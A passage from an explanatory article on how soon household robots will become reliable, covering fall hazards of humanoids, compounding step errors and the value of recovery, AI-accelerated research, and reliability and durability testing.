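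But some household mistakes can injure people. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid that loses power can fall on whoever pressed the button. The fast, forceful leg movements that keep it upright can also hurt someone nearby. Holson therefore prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. These can't climb stairs, so the first robots to reach the third threshold may never reach the second.

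A wheeled robot that tidies and folds laundry will probably face a shorter delay than Waymo did, because its mistakes do little damage and it can start with a few tasks. The early 2030s is therefore a reasonable guess for the third threshold, if customers accept occasional help from a person. Cooking and caring for frail people will probably take longer.

Wide use will take longer still. Brooks points out that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware is slower because someone has to build factories and supply chains. Robot prices are falling fast. The average Unitree humanoid cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. But in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of robot shipments were for entertainment, data collection or research.

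### Twenty steps in a row

Small errors add up over a long chore. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. If each step works 95% of the time, the robot clears the table in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step this rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%. A robot that looks almost perfect in a clip of one step may therefore fail most attempts at a long chore.

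This calculation assumes that the robot never corrects a mistake. If it notices and can undo a share r of its failures, and then tries the step once more, the chance of completing a step becomes:

chance per step = p + (1 − p) × r × p

Here p is the chance of succeeding on any one try. If p is 95% and r is 80%, the result is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%. Over 20 steps, the robot now succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%:

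| Success per try | No repairs | Repairs half its failures | Repairs 80% | Repairs all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds on 95% of tries and repairs 80% of its failures does nearly as well as one that succeeds on 99% and repairs none. Teaching robots to recover may therefore be quicker than eliminating their errors. Rivière and Denain describe a Figure robot that can already recover well. It sorted packages for an hour, sometimes struggling but recovering without any prolonged failure.

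Repairing a failure requires noticing it first, and AI is getting better at noticing. Anthropic found that a robot policy lost most of its performance when older language models supervised it, but kept most of it under the best recent ones.

A robot that met Manifold's 5% limit and did ten chores a day would still need a person's help about every other day. That might be acceptable for a robot that folds towels, but not for one that works while the house is empty.

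Some failures, such as smashing a glass, can't be repaired. Rivière and Denain make the same point about cooking, where timing matters and a burnt meal can't be saved. Physical intuition is most valuable for these failures, because a robot has to foresee them to prevent them.

### If AI does the research

AI that automates research could bring all of these dates forward. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median researcher thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

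Much robotics research is software work, which AI can already speed up, as Claude did when it programmed a robot dog. AI researchers could also design better simulators or find training methods that need less data.

The physical work would then limit the speed of progress. Suppose a reliable household robot is ten years away at the current rate, with six years spent on design, code and simulation and four on building, collecting data and testing. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the total would fall to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Cutting the first part to zero would save only about another seven months. The six-to-four split is invented, but under any split the total can't fall below the time the physical work takes.

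Better simulation could shrink the physical part. But Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, warns of "blind gymnasts", robots that perform a practised routine well until they meet an unexpected kerb or a small child. World models may make simulations messier and more realistic, though they also perform poorly in situations outside their training data. Hindustan Times points out that someone eventually has to collect that data in real homes. The start-up Asimov does this by sending staff who wear sensors to clean customers' homes, and the first three-hour clean is free. If companies sold enough robots, the robots could collect the data themselves. One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots would gather it faster than people add videos to YouTube.

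Opinions differ widely about how much the physical world will slow AI down. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the research group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about a much higher threshold, the point at which AI systems could sustain themselves and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen. They also discuss tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's unwritten skills, which an AI doing research can't look up however fast it reads.

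Durability tests are hard to speed up too. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, that test takes 231 days, and running it on 100 wires at once doesn't shorten it.

Reliability tests are easier to split among many robots. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 chores, engineers need about 3,000 chores in a row without a failure. At ten minutes each, that takes one robot 500 hours, or 100 robots five hours. But the robots would have to work in varied real homes, with pets and moved furniture, and engineers would need to repeat the test after any major change to the model.
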